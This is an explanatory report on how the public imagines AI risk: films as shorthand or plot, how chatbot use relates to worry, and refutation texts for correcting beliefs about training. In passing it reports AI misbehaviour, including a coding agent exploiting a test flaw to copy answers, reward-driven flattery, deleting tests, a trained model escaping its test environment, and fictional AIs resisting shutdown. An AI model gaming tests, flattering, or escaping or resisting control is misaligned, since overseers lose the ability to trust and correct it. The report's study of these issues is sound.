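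The students did not expect the futures they could picture best. Most thought films contain some truth but greatly exaggerate it. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. They typically placed the very bad futures 100 to 200 years away and thought helpful household robots were much more likely.

How far off people think an AI takeover is matters as much as whether they doubt it will happen. Someone who expects one in 150 years already accepts that AI could escape human control, so explaining how that might happen would tell them little they need to know. Their main disagreement with Christiano, who sees a high risk within three years, is about timing, and they have no obvious reason to care what an AI company releases this year.

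Eight of the 60 students said that science fiction had not influenced them, and seven of these eight had mentioned it unprompted. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people who feel unaffected may still draw on films. But the other students mentioned science fiction at a similar rate (43 of 52, or 83%, compared with 88%), so mentioning a film is a poor indicator of whether a person feels influenced by it. A student may name *The Matrix* just because the interviewer will know it.

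The counts can't be generalized to the public. The participants were young, educated and from one city, and they had probably seen more dystopian stories than their grandparents had. With only 60 students, each one also accounts for nearly two percentage points. The interviews are better evidence of how people use films than of how many people do.

### Forecast, shorthand and plot

A person who says that a powerful AI would be "like the Terminator" could mean at least three things.

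| Use of the film | What the person means | What they might add if asked to go on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | Something like this will happen | When they expect it |
| Shorthand | An idea they already had, under a name everyone knows | The same idea without the film |
| Plot | The film supplies the steps from a clever machine to a disaster | Details from the film, such as the war or the robots' guns |

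In about a third of the interviews, students used a film as shorthand. One answered the question about a bad future with "Like the Matrix!" The student who described the burning city used a film's plot instead, taking the sides and the order of events from a film he could barely remember. Vicsek and Pinter think using plots matters more than using films as shorthand, because a plot determines which futures people can describe.

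The idea that people use films as shorthand comes from earlier research on other technologies. For *Science fiction fears?*, Hughes and Kitzinger (2008) held 20 group discussions with 133 people in England and Wales about genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cells and cloning, and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Participants named more than 40 books, films and programmes. Some scientists complain that fiction makes the public afraid of science, and these references might seem to confirm that.

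However, people didn't worry most about the technologies they linked most closely to fiction. Nanotechnology had the closest ties to science fiction, which was often the first thing people remembered about it, yet it worried them least. GM crops worried them most, though hardly anyone could name a story about them. When pressed, people in three groups suggested "Jack and the Beanstalk". Their objections to GM crops were about big companies, the food they ate and the British countryside. Three technologies are too few to establish a rule, but ranking these three by how often people mentioned films would have given the wrong order of public fear.

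When people did think a fictional danger could become real, they usually gave reasons from history, such as the thalidomide scandal, "mad cow" disease or the atomic bomb. A group of Muslim women brought up science fiction in which machines identify people on sight. They connected this with the suspicion they had faced since the attacks of September 11, 2001, which made them fear that a government would use nanotechnology to watch them.

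Only one group clearly mistook fiction for fact. Its members had never heard of stem cell research, and they believed that a human clone would be the same age as the original, think the same thoughts and even blink at the same time. After the researcher explained the science, they decided that films had misled them and asked for scientists to educate people like them.

People can also mention a story to mock a fear. One woman laughed at the nickname "Frankenfoods" because it made her think of monster carrots chasing people down the street. *Public Perception* describes visitors to a science museum in Chicago who made similar jokes about nanotechnology. A researcher who counted every such remark as a sign of fear would misread some of them.

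People took hopeful ideas from fiction more seriously than frightening ones. They pointed out that *Star Trek* had flip phones before anyone could buy one, and some looked forward to cars that park themselves.

### What changed after ChatGPT

Many students in the first round of interviews had never used an advanced AI system. Several had tried Siri but didn't think of it as real AI. Films were often their main source of ideas about what AI might become.

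By the second round, many participants had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they based more of their expectations on what these programs could do. They talked more about misinformation, job losses and whether AI makes fair decisions. They relied less on films, but even with this experience, many still didn't find it easy to imagine the future.

Some students thought that using AI showed how much films exaggerate. Others found the films more believable than before, and wondered what would come next if ChatGPT could already talk so fluently. Opinions about creativity changed more clearly. In the first round, students often assumed that AI would not produce real art in the foreseeable future, but in the second, some worried that it was already taking over from artists.

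Vicsek and Pinter don't give numbers for these changes. They also spoke to different students each time, so nobody knows whether any individual changed their mind. News coverage of AI changed between the two rounds too, which may have affected students who never used ChatGPT. The second round ended in February 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside websites. Films might be more useful again in a third round, since people can see a chatbot's mistakes for themselves but have no everyday experience of an AI that escapes from a test.

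### What a plot makes easy to picture

A single plot can give viewers several parts of the experts' account. In *The Terminator* and its first sequel, the military trusts Skynet to run its defences, people try to switch it off, and it fights back because it sees them as a threat. The story therefore includes a system with access to weapons, a failed attempt to correct it and a disaster that nobody can contain. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good, the pseudonymous writer skluug points out that Skynet attacks to protect itself, not out of hatred. This is close to the argument that a system with almost any aim has a reason to avoid being switched off.

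But people reason with the plot they remember. skluug quotes Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has written about the risks of AI, as saying that the robots in the story "develop a deep loathing for humanity". If she remembers it that way, many other viewers probably do too.

The film also leaves out training. Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 one morning, while in the experts' account developers reward one thing and the system learns to pursue another. Someone who reasons from Skynet may expect danger only when a machine becomes self-aware, and see none in a machine that scores well on its tests.

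*2001: A Space Odyssey* comes closer to misalignment. HAL turns on the crew when they discuss disconnecting it, because it thinks this would endanger the mission. A scholar quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) called this an "error of specification", since the system ranked the mission above the crew's lives. People gave HAL its mission, so viewers can trace the harm to what its makers asked for.

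There is some evidence that stories can help people think of harms they would otherwise miss. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), some participants read stories about AI in healthcare, some read and discussed them, and a control group did neither. The researchers sorted the harms that people named into 17 types and measured how evenly the answers were spread, using a quantity called Shannon entropy:

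```
H = -(p1 x log2 p1 + p2 x log2 p2 + ...)

p1, p2, ... = the share of answers in each type of harm
2^H = the number of equally common types that would give the same H
```

| Group | Entropy (H) | Equivalent number of equally common types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 2.329 | 5.0 |
| Read stories | 2.927 | 7.6 |
| Read and discussed stories | 3.701 | 13.0 |

In the control group, about 79% of the answers were about damage to health, loss of a service or loss of privacy. Only the people who discussed the stories named political harms or violence that technology makes easier. Discussion seems to have added more than reading did, but a longer list of harms is not necessarily more accurate. These stories also dealt with only one use of AI. A famous film could instead narrow the range of harms people name, because it gives millions of people the same plot.

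### "This sounds like science fiction"

Resemblance to a film can also give people a reason to dismiss a danger. Piper thinks wild science fiction has damaged efforts to explain the risks of AI, because people who picture the Terminator will find the whole subject ridiculous. The campaign group ControlAI seems to meet this reaction often, since its *Handling Common Reactions* includes "This sounds like science fiction" among the replies its supporters should prepare for.

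It is hard to tell how many people dismiss the risk because it resembles a film plot. Only 2.9% of those who rejected the CAIS statement called the fear science fiction, but others who called it "overblown" may have had films in mind. Vicsek and Pinter suspect that people dismiss real concerns for this reason, though they infer this from the students' general scepticism. A few students thought films were so unfair to AI that they had come to view it more favourably. In Engagious' groups, however, some participants thought of films when they heard about a real incident and became readier to believe in a catastrophe.

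A simple reply is that a scenario's resemblance to a film doesn't show how likely it is. Screenwriters choose plots because they are exciting, and exciting events can be likely or unlikely. *Nathan Robinson's Primary Argument Against AI Risk* adds that nuclear war and more than five degrees of global warming also sound like science fiction, but people would be foolish to ignore either for that reason.

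The reply is nearly right. Resemblance would count as evidence against a scenario if films showed disasters that never happen more often than disasters that do. The size of the effect follows from Bayes' rule:

```
new odds = old odds x (chance that a real future disaster resembles a film)
                      / (chance that a false alarm resembles a film)
```

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI takeover at 5%, and thinks that 60% of real future disasters resemble a film, compared with 80% of false alarms. Noticing that an AI takeover resembles a film should lower their estimate from 5% to about 3.8%. If the two percentages were equal, the resemblance shouldn't change the estimate. Either way, the person would still need to look at the evidence about AI.

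*Current AI harms are also sci-fi* makes a similar point with examples of present-day AI harms that were once science fiction. Anyone who had dismissed every idea that sounded like science fiction would have been wrong about them. One commenter replies that teleportation and faster-than-light travel are still nowhere near happening, and that a person who finds an idea credible largely because of science fiction is probably making a mistake. That is a fair warning about the person's reasons, but the idea could still be true, and someone else may have better reasons for believing it. The reply also exposes a weakness in ControlAI's advice to mention technologies that people once thought impossible. Those examples show that sceptics can be wrong, but leave out the predictions that sceptics were right to doubt.

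skluug goes further and argues that campaigners should stop denying the resemblance. Writers and researchers both start from the idea that people may build something more powerful than themselves that doesn't share their goals, so it is no surprise that their scenarios look alike. If a campaigner insists that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines killing everyone, listeners may think they have misunderstood or that the campaigner is hiding something. skluug also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out at about the time that efforts to track asteroids gained political support. A comet had also hit Jupiter a few years earlier, so the films may not deserve much of the credit.

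### Whether takeover stories distract from present harms

Some critics think the experts' own scenarios are too much like films. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found by searching two academic databases in September 2024. Many of the papers compared AI with humans, and a considerable share defined an out-of-control AI by traits such as consciousness, sentience or autonomy. Almost none discussed the chips, money and political decisions that any future AI would depend on. The critics argue that this leaves an emotional and dramatic plot that attracts politicians and journalists.

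The complaint that scenarios skip over chips and money is a good one, because films skip over them too. More scenarios should be tested with the RAND team's question of how an AI would keep running after its maintenance workers had died. The complaint about consciousness applies to those papers, but the argument that leads from rewards to catastrophe doesn't depend on consciousness. The review also predates the experiment on o3's promises, which measured the behaviour of a real model rather than a hypothetical future one.

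Experts can be too quick to call something fiction. Chubb and colleagues interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020, and almost all of them thought superintelligence belonged more to fiction than to reality. One dismissed the threats to jobs and to humanity, arguing that no AI system could do "anything like what most humans can do", but within six years AI was routinely writing software.

Other critics, including Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, worry mainly that a focus on extinction may keep people from dealing with the harm AI does now. Vicsek and Pinter share this concern because their students described machine uprisings vividly but had less to say about problems such as biased algorithms. However, the interviewers had asked the students to imagine the distant future, which may be why they said less about current problems.

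Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI as a threat to humanity makes people less concerned about its present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the UK. Some participants read five news items about the threat to humanity, others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants who read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their concern about present harms did not consistently fall. All groups thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

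One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

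Reading five headlines is far less exposure than years of films and news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments do not show whether talk of extinction affects research funding and regulation. Although people can worry about two risks at once, a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide how many will look for signs of an AI takeover and how many will check hiring software for bias.

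## How using chatbots changes what people believe about AI

When Americans think of AI, chatbots now come to mind more often than robots or science fiction. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked people which technology they thought of first. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. The students interviewed in Budapest after ChatGPT's release also relied less on films than those interviewed before it.

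Someone who uses a chatbot every day might come to understand it better, see more of a mind in it or worry less about it. There is some evidence on all three, but most of it compares people who use AI with people who don't, and the two groups may have differed before the first group started using it.

### Using a chatbot and understanding it

Regular users in the Searchlight survey understood chatbots no better than anyone else. Only 27% of them knew that a chatbot predicts words, and Mishra adds that 44% thought it looks answers up in a database.

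Using a chatbot reveals little about how it works, because a chat window looks the same whatever software is behind it. A person who asks for the capital of Peru and gets "Lima" has seen what they would expect from a database. Use could teach people how often a chatbot is wrong, but only if they find out the right answers.

People may sometimes learn little about a chatbot's reliability from using it. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) describes an experiment in which 410 Americans judged 40 times which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they were told was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves. When it contradicted them, they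 switched in 58% of cases, which left their accuracy almost unchanged.

People who happened to get better advice were no more willing to follow it. People switched slightly more often in the second half of the task (60%) than in the first (57%), so a run of mediocre advice had not put them off. The task was short and didn't reveal the right answers, but much everyday use is similar, since few people check a population figure after a chatbot supplies it.

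People notice when a chatbot's mistakes harm them. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of the company's chatbot Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. Unreliability was their most common concern, raised by 26.7%. In a broader count that covered each whole interview, 37% described unreliability as a harm, and 79% of that group had experienced it themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers interviewed had experienced it.

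Users learn that chatbots make mistakes, but they may not learn why. One Brazilian user, who had taken photos to prove a chatbot wrong, compared it to "a person who wouldn't admit their mistake". This natural comparison explains the error by giving the chatbot a stubborn personality.

### Whether users see more of a mind

In July 2023 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming gave 300 Americans a short description of ChatGPT and asked them to rate its capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100 (clearly conscious). Two-thirds chose a number above 1, and people who used such tools more often gave higher ratings. The study became widely known through headlines such as Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, which overstates the result because the two-thirds includes anyone who answered as low as 2 out of 100.

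The 2025 experiment included the same question, which participants answered in the summer of 2024. 57% chose a number above 1, but the median rating was only 6. The typical participant evidently thought ChatGPT was very unlikely to be conscious but didn't want to rule it out. That isn't obviously a mistake, because scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness even for humans, and *AI and Consciousness* defends agnosticism on those grounds. A survey of 1,736 people in Poland, *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, found a higher share above the minimum, 74%.

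The link with use did not hold up so well. Colombatto and colleagues asked the 410 participants how often they used three kinds of AI, on a scale with seven steps between "never" and "more than once a day". Each step up went with a change in the consciousness rating they gave ChatGPT:

```
Companion apps, such as Replika      +4.50 points per step
Chatbots, such as ChatGPT            +0.30 points per step
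Voice assistants, such as Siri       -0.02 points per step
```

Over all seven steps, that comes to about 32 points for companion apps, which give users a character to befriend, and about 2 points for chatbots. The 2-point difference could easily be due to chance. Perhaps some of the heavy users in 2023 also used companion apps, which would explain why use seemed to matter more in the earlier study.

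Replika users tended to see more consciousness in ChatGPT, which is odd because it is a different product. They may generalise from a companion that talks about its feelings, or people who readily see minds in machines may be more likely to want a companion app. Participants answered all these questions in one sitting, so their answers fit both explanations.

Random assignment can separate the two, and the 2025 experiment happens to include a small test of this kind. Researchers randomly assigned half the participants to do the country task before rating ChatGPT's consciousness and half to do it afterwards. Those who had already seen ChatGPT's supposed advice rated it 5.5 points higher, but the plausible range runs from almost zero to 11 points, and a second statistical test showed no clear evidence of an effect. Colombatto and colleagues also cite work by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone in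 which people attributed more mental capacities to ChatGPT after as few as three answers from it. Those capacities may include reasoning, and it is sensible to think better of a machine's reasoning after reading a good answer.

A longer conversation doesn't necessarily convince people that a machine has feelings. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited passers-by at places such as fairs, shops and a museum to talk for 15 minutes with Jackie, a companion they had made in Replika. Beforehand, participants rated the capacity of AI in general to feel at 2.31 on a seven-point scale. Afterwards they rated Jackie's at 2.29. Because these ratings concern different things, they don't measure a change of mind, but they give no sign that the conversation convinced people Jackie could feel. Before talking to Jackie, half the participants had read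 that it had a "deep mind and emotion" and half that it had neither. Since everyone had the conversation, the experiment tested the effect of the description rather than of talking to Jackie.

Some participants asked Jackie whether it was alive or had a mind. Popular chatbots usually answer this question by saying they aren't conscious. *AI and Consciousness* attributes such answers largely to how developers train their systems to respond, so users mostly learn what the developer wanted the chatbot to say.

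The AIMS survey found no rise between 2023 and late 2024 in the belief that sentient AI already exists, even though chatbots were spreading fast. If ordinary use made many people believe in conscious machines, national surveys should have shown a rise by now.

The belief that AI will have goals of its own matters more for misalignment, and it seems fairly common among users. *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models*, from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 40% of American users of language models thought the models would probably develop their own identity and goals. The figure covers only users, who may have held this view before they started using the models.

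### Users worry less

The largest survey on AI use and worry about AI comes from Anthropic (2026), a company that sells AI. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the company in November and December 2025. Participants read a list of 20 possible harms, marked the ones that concerned them and rated how worried they were.

| Worry | People who use AI at work every day | People who never use it |
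| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will take jobs | 54% | 70% |
| People will become unable to think for themselves | 46% | 62% |

About 6% of Americans used AI daily both at work and in their personal lives, and they were less worried than the public about every harm listed. These harms included a rogue AI destroying civilisation, which was the least common worry among the public, at 27%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

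Anthropic would benefit if people concluded that trying AI will calm their fears, but an outside firm collected the data, and Anthropic is cautious about what caused the gaps. It suggests that experience may build useful skills or reveal AI's limits, though it attributes the heaviest users' low worry mostly to the outlook of early adopters. Nearly two-thirds of the heaviest users said they were quick to adopt new technology, compared with 30% of the public.

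The heaviest users were less worried about AI, but 74% of them wanted the government involved in it, compared with 71% of everyone. They were, however, less inclined to slow its development.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used interviews with Claude users to compare interviewees' fears for their own jobs with the share of their occupation's tasks that Claude was already doing for its users. People in the top quarter of occupations by that share mentioned the fear three times as often as those in the bottom quarter. Software engineers, for example, were more worried than primary school teachers.

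Worry also varied with how much AI had sped up people's work. It was high among people AI had slowed down, such as artists who found it too rigid to help them but expected it to flood their market. Among everyone else, worry rose with the size of the speed-up. Someone whose four-hour task now takes 20 minutes may reasonably wonder how many people their employer will need. The company used Claude to infer jobs, speed-ups and fears from free conversation, so some of the classifications will be wrong. Still, the pattern suggests that finding AI useful can frighten people as well as reassure them.

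### How use and concern can rise together

Concern about AI has grown in the U.S. along with its use, although one might expect wider use to reduce concern if users worry less. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. According to TechSpot, Pew's figure for chatbot use was 49% of adults in February 2026, up from 33% two years earlier, though Pew reworded the question in between, which may account for part of the increase.

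An invented town of 100 people shows that there is no contradiction:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who use AI | 20 | 50 |
| Worried users | 8 (40% of users) | 25 (50% of users) |
| Worried non-users | 48 (60% of non-users) | 35 (70% of non-users) |
| Everyone who is worried | 56 | 60 |

AI use has more than doubled and the share of people who worry about AI has risen, yet in both years that share was 20 percentage points lower among users than among non-users. This could happen because using AI makes people less worried. Suppose 20 out of 100 people use AI in the first year and 50 in the second. Suppose also that without any AI use, 60 would have worried in the first year and, after a year of alarming news, 70 in the second. If using AI lowers a person's chance of worrying by 20 percentage points, 56 people worry in the first year and 60 in the second.

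The same table could also arise if using AI has no effect on worry, but calmer people are more likely to start using it. In that case, the news worries four more people, and 30 people start using AI, 17 of whom are worried. Of the 50 who still don't use it, 35 are worried.

If everyone in the town started using AI, the number of worried people would fall to 50 under the first explanation but stay at 60 under the second. A survey that compares users with non-users can't show which would happen, even with 51,993 participants.

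The timing of the main rise in national concern about AI suggests that chatbot use had little to do with it. Concern jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, when fewer than a quarter of adults had used ChatGPT, and has stayed almost level since. Most of the newly concerned people probably got their impression of AI from something else, such as the news or other people.

But age groups have moved in different directions. The first column of the table below comes from Pew's February survey, as reported by Search Engine Journal, and the others come from McClain and Park.

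| Age | Use chatbots, 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 43% | 61% | 59% |

The youngest adults use chatbots the most, and their concern about AI has grown the most since 2023. This suggests that use doesn't reliably calm people, but it doesn't show that use alarms them, because young adults have other reasons to be concerned. Many are looking for their first job, and the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. The table also combines users and non-users in each age group, so the increase in concern could have come from either.

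### Who chooses to use AI

Non-users' explanations suggest that attitudes affect use. Gizmodo reports that 83% of people who avoid chatbots told Pew they did so because they weren't interested, 79% because they were concerned about their personal information and 76% because they didn't trust the answers to be accurate. Someone who stays away because of such worries will show up in a survey as a worried non-user, although avoiding chatbots didn't cause the worry. About seven in ten non-users told Gottfried and colleagues that they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months.

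Differences in education probably don't explain why users worry less about jobs. Anthropic's heaviest users were more likely than average to have a degree, but Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to worry about job loss than those who had not gone beyond high school. Users' education should therefore make them more worried. A person's general attitude to new technology is a likelier explanation, but it is harder to measure.

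Surveying people before and after they start using AI would help separate the effects of use from those of temperament. A better study would give a randomly chosen half of a group free access and some training, then compare the two halves a year later. Even that would measure the effect only on people willing to take up the offer, and the most worried might refuse.

### What mistakes and good service teach

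A chatbot's mistakes can lead users to opposite conclusions about how dangerous AI is. A user who has watched a chatbot invent a book may decide that AI is too stupid to threaten anyone, or that its makers don't fully control it. The second conclusion is sounder, because a system can be bad at one task and very good at another, and today's mistakes are a poor guide to what next year's systems will do. Many users seem to expect improvement. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that close to six in ten of the users it surveyed expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work tasks within a year.

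Users can learn more about misalignment from a chatbot's flattery than from an invented book. In the interviews with Claude users, 10.8% were concerned that AI is too agreeable, while 6.7% raised existential risk. One American, who thought Claude had reinforced a distorted view of family problems, said it "should have been more critical of me". A chatbot that has learned to please its raters instead of helping people is mildly misaligned. Users can therefore see the first two steps of the experts' argument in their own chats, though nothing there connects the flattery to training.

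Good service, on the other hand, teaches people to expect more good service. That is reasonable for ordinary requests, but it provides little evidence about rare failures. Imagine a chatbot that does something seriously harmful in one conversation in a million, and a person who has ten conversations a day for ten years:

```
chance of ever seeing it = 1 - (1 - p)^n

p = 1/1,000,000
n = 10 x 365 x 10 = 36,500

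chance of ever seeing it = about 3.6%
```

More than 96% of such users would go a decade without seeing the failure. If 100 million people used the chatbot this much, the failure would still happen about 1,000 times a day. Personal experience is even less informative about a system that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave.

People also come to rely on AI because it is helpful, and those who rely on it most are not always the most worried about dependence. Anthropic asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. About a third of those who did not worry about dependence expected significant disruption, compared with about a fifth of those who did worry. People who rely heavily on AI would lose more in a shutdown, so they may be slower to support one.

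### Handing over a whole task

Using an agent could teach people something about AI that using a chatbot can't. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program may watch it try one method, fail, and find another that nobody suggested. After that, it is harder to think of AI as a calculator that waits for each instruction. If the agent deletes a test instead of fixing the fault the test exposed, the user also sees how a system can do what a request literally says while defeating its purpose.

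However, many people hand over a task so that they don't have to watch it being done. Someone who leaves an agent to work for two hours and comes back to a finished program learns what the agent can do, but not whether it took a shortcut or used a password it shouldn't have.

The closest evidence comes from about 9,700 Claude users whose survey answers Anthropic linked to records of how they used the chatbot. Those who more often gave it whole tasks with little further input thought AI could do more of their work. They were also more optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. Seeing AI complete a task may make people feel more capable, or enthusiasts may be more willing to delegate. The pattern held after Anthropic controlled for how long people had used Claude, a rough measure of enthusiasm, but the company acknowledges that it can't rule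 out the second explanation.

The measure of delegation also included simple requests such as translating a document, so a person could score high without having used an agent. The optimism was about people's working lives over the next year, and a programmer who expects agents to raise her pay may still think that an agent could get out of control.

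## Which beliefs help or hinder an understanding of misalignment, and what changes them

Hardly anyone outside the field has beliefs about AI that cover all five links in the argument from a badly chosen reward to a catastrophe. But most common beliefs make some part of that argument easier to accept and another harder. The entries in this table follow from what each belief implies, and nobody has tested them in a survey.

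| Belief | What it makes easier to accept | What it makes harder to accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot looks up answers in a database | Nothing in the argument | That it could have an aim at all |
| AI does only what people program it to do | That developers can ask for the wrong thing | That it can learn an aim nobody wrote |
| People can always switch it off | Nothing in the argument | That correction could fail and harm could spread |
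| A dangerous AI would be conscious and hate us | That it could have aims of its own | That those aims come from training |
| Robot armies will attack us | That AI will have access to dangerous things | That ordinary office software could do serious harm |
| AI is a tool that is dangerous in bad hands | That AI gives people the power to do harm | That harm can happen when everyone means well |
| Computers follow instructions literally | That a badly chosen reward gives bad results | That a system can register what people meant and still do something else |
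| Recommendation systems chase clicks | That a system can pursue a number at people's expense | That its makers could lose control of it too |

Whether a belief is true doesn't determine whether it helps people understand misalignment. Criminals do misuse AI, but someone who thinks only of criminals will respond to any AI accident by asking who was behind it. Someone who expects AI to become a conscious villain is probably wrong about what makes it dangerous, but already accepts that an AI could act on its own aims. People also seem to find AI slightly more threatening when it is autonomous, even if it has no feelings, so an explanation of misalignment may not need to mention consciousness.

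The last two beliefs in the table are the most useful starting points because they come from everyday experience. Most people have been frustrated by a computer that did what they typed instead of what they meant, so they will easily understand the boat-racing game in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which an agent learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. But they may conclude that AI does harm only by misunderstanding people, and that clearer instructions would prevent the harm.

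Recommendation systems come closer to the experts' argument. If a video site rewards its system for minutes watched, and angry people watch for longer, the system will learn to recommend videos that make people angry, without any engineer instructing it to. But the site earns money from those minutes, so people may blame greed and see the problem as AI in bad hands. The example would be clearer if the company also lost out, for instance because the system kept people up so late that they cancelled their subscriptions.

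### A man who hears that a coding agent cheated

OpenAI also describes a case from recent training in which an agent had to recreate a software package. The agent found a flaw in the testing interface, used it to access the original package, copied that into its answer and received a high reward.

Someone who believes AI does only what people program it to do can accept every word of this story and still keep that belief.

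| What his friend tells him | What he makes of it |
| --- | --- |
| The developers rewarded the agent for passing tests | Naturally, since somebody has to tell it what to do |
| It copied the original instead of writing its own version | It found the easiest way to do what they said |
| Nobody told it to copy | Nobody told it not to, so the programmers slipped up |
| Training then made it more likely to cheat again | They programmed it to repeat what works |

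He may even become more confident, because he would have expected a careless programmer. He would forbid copying and hire someone more careful. Much of this is sensible, since the developers did leave a flaw and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cheating methods it has observed (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

His last answer is nearly right too, but he hasn't thought about what follows from it. The fact he is missing is that training strengthens whatever earns a reward, including methods that nobody thought of. Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Suppose the agent happens to cheat in 1% of its early attempts. The task is hard, so honest attempts pass the tests 20% of the time, while cheating passes 90% of the time. In a much simplified version of training, each method becomes more or less common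 according to how often it succeeds:

```
new share of cheating = old share x 90% / average pass rate
```

| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts that cheat | 1% | 4% | 17% | 48% | 81% | 95% |

The programmers wrote this rule, but it contains nothing about cheating and would have spread any other method that passed as often. If honest attempts passed 80% of the time, cheating would still make up less than 2% of attempts after five rounds. So the danger is greatest when the task is too hard to do honestly.

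The man can still reply that the programmers should fix the tests. They should, but by then the agent may have learned to cheat in other situations. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of its model Opus 4.8 on 80 sets of tasks it had flagged as possible to cheat on. By the end of training, the model cheated in 40% of its attempts. Anthropic then put the model in a simulation based on a real break-in from July 2026, and it escaped from its test environment in 11% of runs. Anthropic had left out its usual safety training and monitoring, and it calls the set-up plausible but pessimistic.

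His friend could check whether his understanding of training has changed by asking about a new case, such as a customer service chatbot that developers reward for five-star ratings. It has changed if he predicts that the chatbot will learn to flatter customers or beg for stars, but if he says it will be fine as long as the programmers are careful, he has learned a story about a coding agent without changing how he thinks training works.

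### Why another fact may change nothing

Psychologists call this kind of shift conceptual change. In one long-standing account, people replace an idea only once they become dissatisfied with it. The man has no reason to be dissatisfied, because his picture accounts for everything his friend said. He could learn many other facts, such as how many chips or how much text training takes, with as little effect on that picture.

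*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) summarises another explanation, from research on memory. Learning something new doesn't erase what a person believed before, so the old belief can return whenever something brings it to mind. If a text mentions the old belief and the correct one close together, the reader thinks of both at once and has a chance to favour the correct one. Someone who believes AI is programmed and reads an explanation of training that never mentions programming might remember both ideas without noticing that they conflict.

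A refutation text therefore has three parts: the common belief, a plain statement that it is wrong, and the correct explanation. One for the man might read:

1. Many people think an AI system does only what programmers tell it to do.
2. That is wrong about chatbots and AI agents.
3. Programmers write the software that trains the system. Training then strengthens whatever earns a high score, including methods that nobody thought of.

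No published experiment seems to have tested whether refutation texts change beliefs about misalignment, but these texts have worked well in science teaching. Danielson and colleagues combined 294 results from 71 articles and found that refutation texts reduced misconceptions more than other texts did. None of the 26 features they examined, such as the topic and the reader's attitudes, changed how well the texts worked.

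Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, found a moderate benefit of 0.41 standard deviations across 44 comparisons with 3,869 people. With a benefit of that size, a random person who read a refutation would score higher than a random person from the comparison group about 61% of the time. Danielson and colleagues note that refutation reliably changes beliefs about single claims, such as whether genetically modified foods are safe. A mental model contains many claims, so one short text may not be enough to change it.

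A conversation can address a person's own reasons for believing something. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) recruited 375 people who believed a myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. Each person explained why they believed it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a short conversation with a chatbot that argued against the myth, a textbook passage about it, or an unrelated chat. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100.

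| Group | Before | Straight after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation about the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

The tailored conversation worked best at first, but after two months the researchers could no longer reliably distinguish its effect from the passage's. The passage dealt with the myth only indirectly, so the experiment doesn't show how the conversation would compare with a direct refutation.

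Belief also fell by 14 points among people who had only had an unrelated chat. This is probably because the researchers chose each person's strongest belief, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time. Without the comparison between groups, a chat about cats would have seemed fairly effective at correcting myths about the brain. The same problem affects any study of beliefs about AI that measures people before and after an explanation but has no control group.

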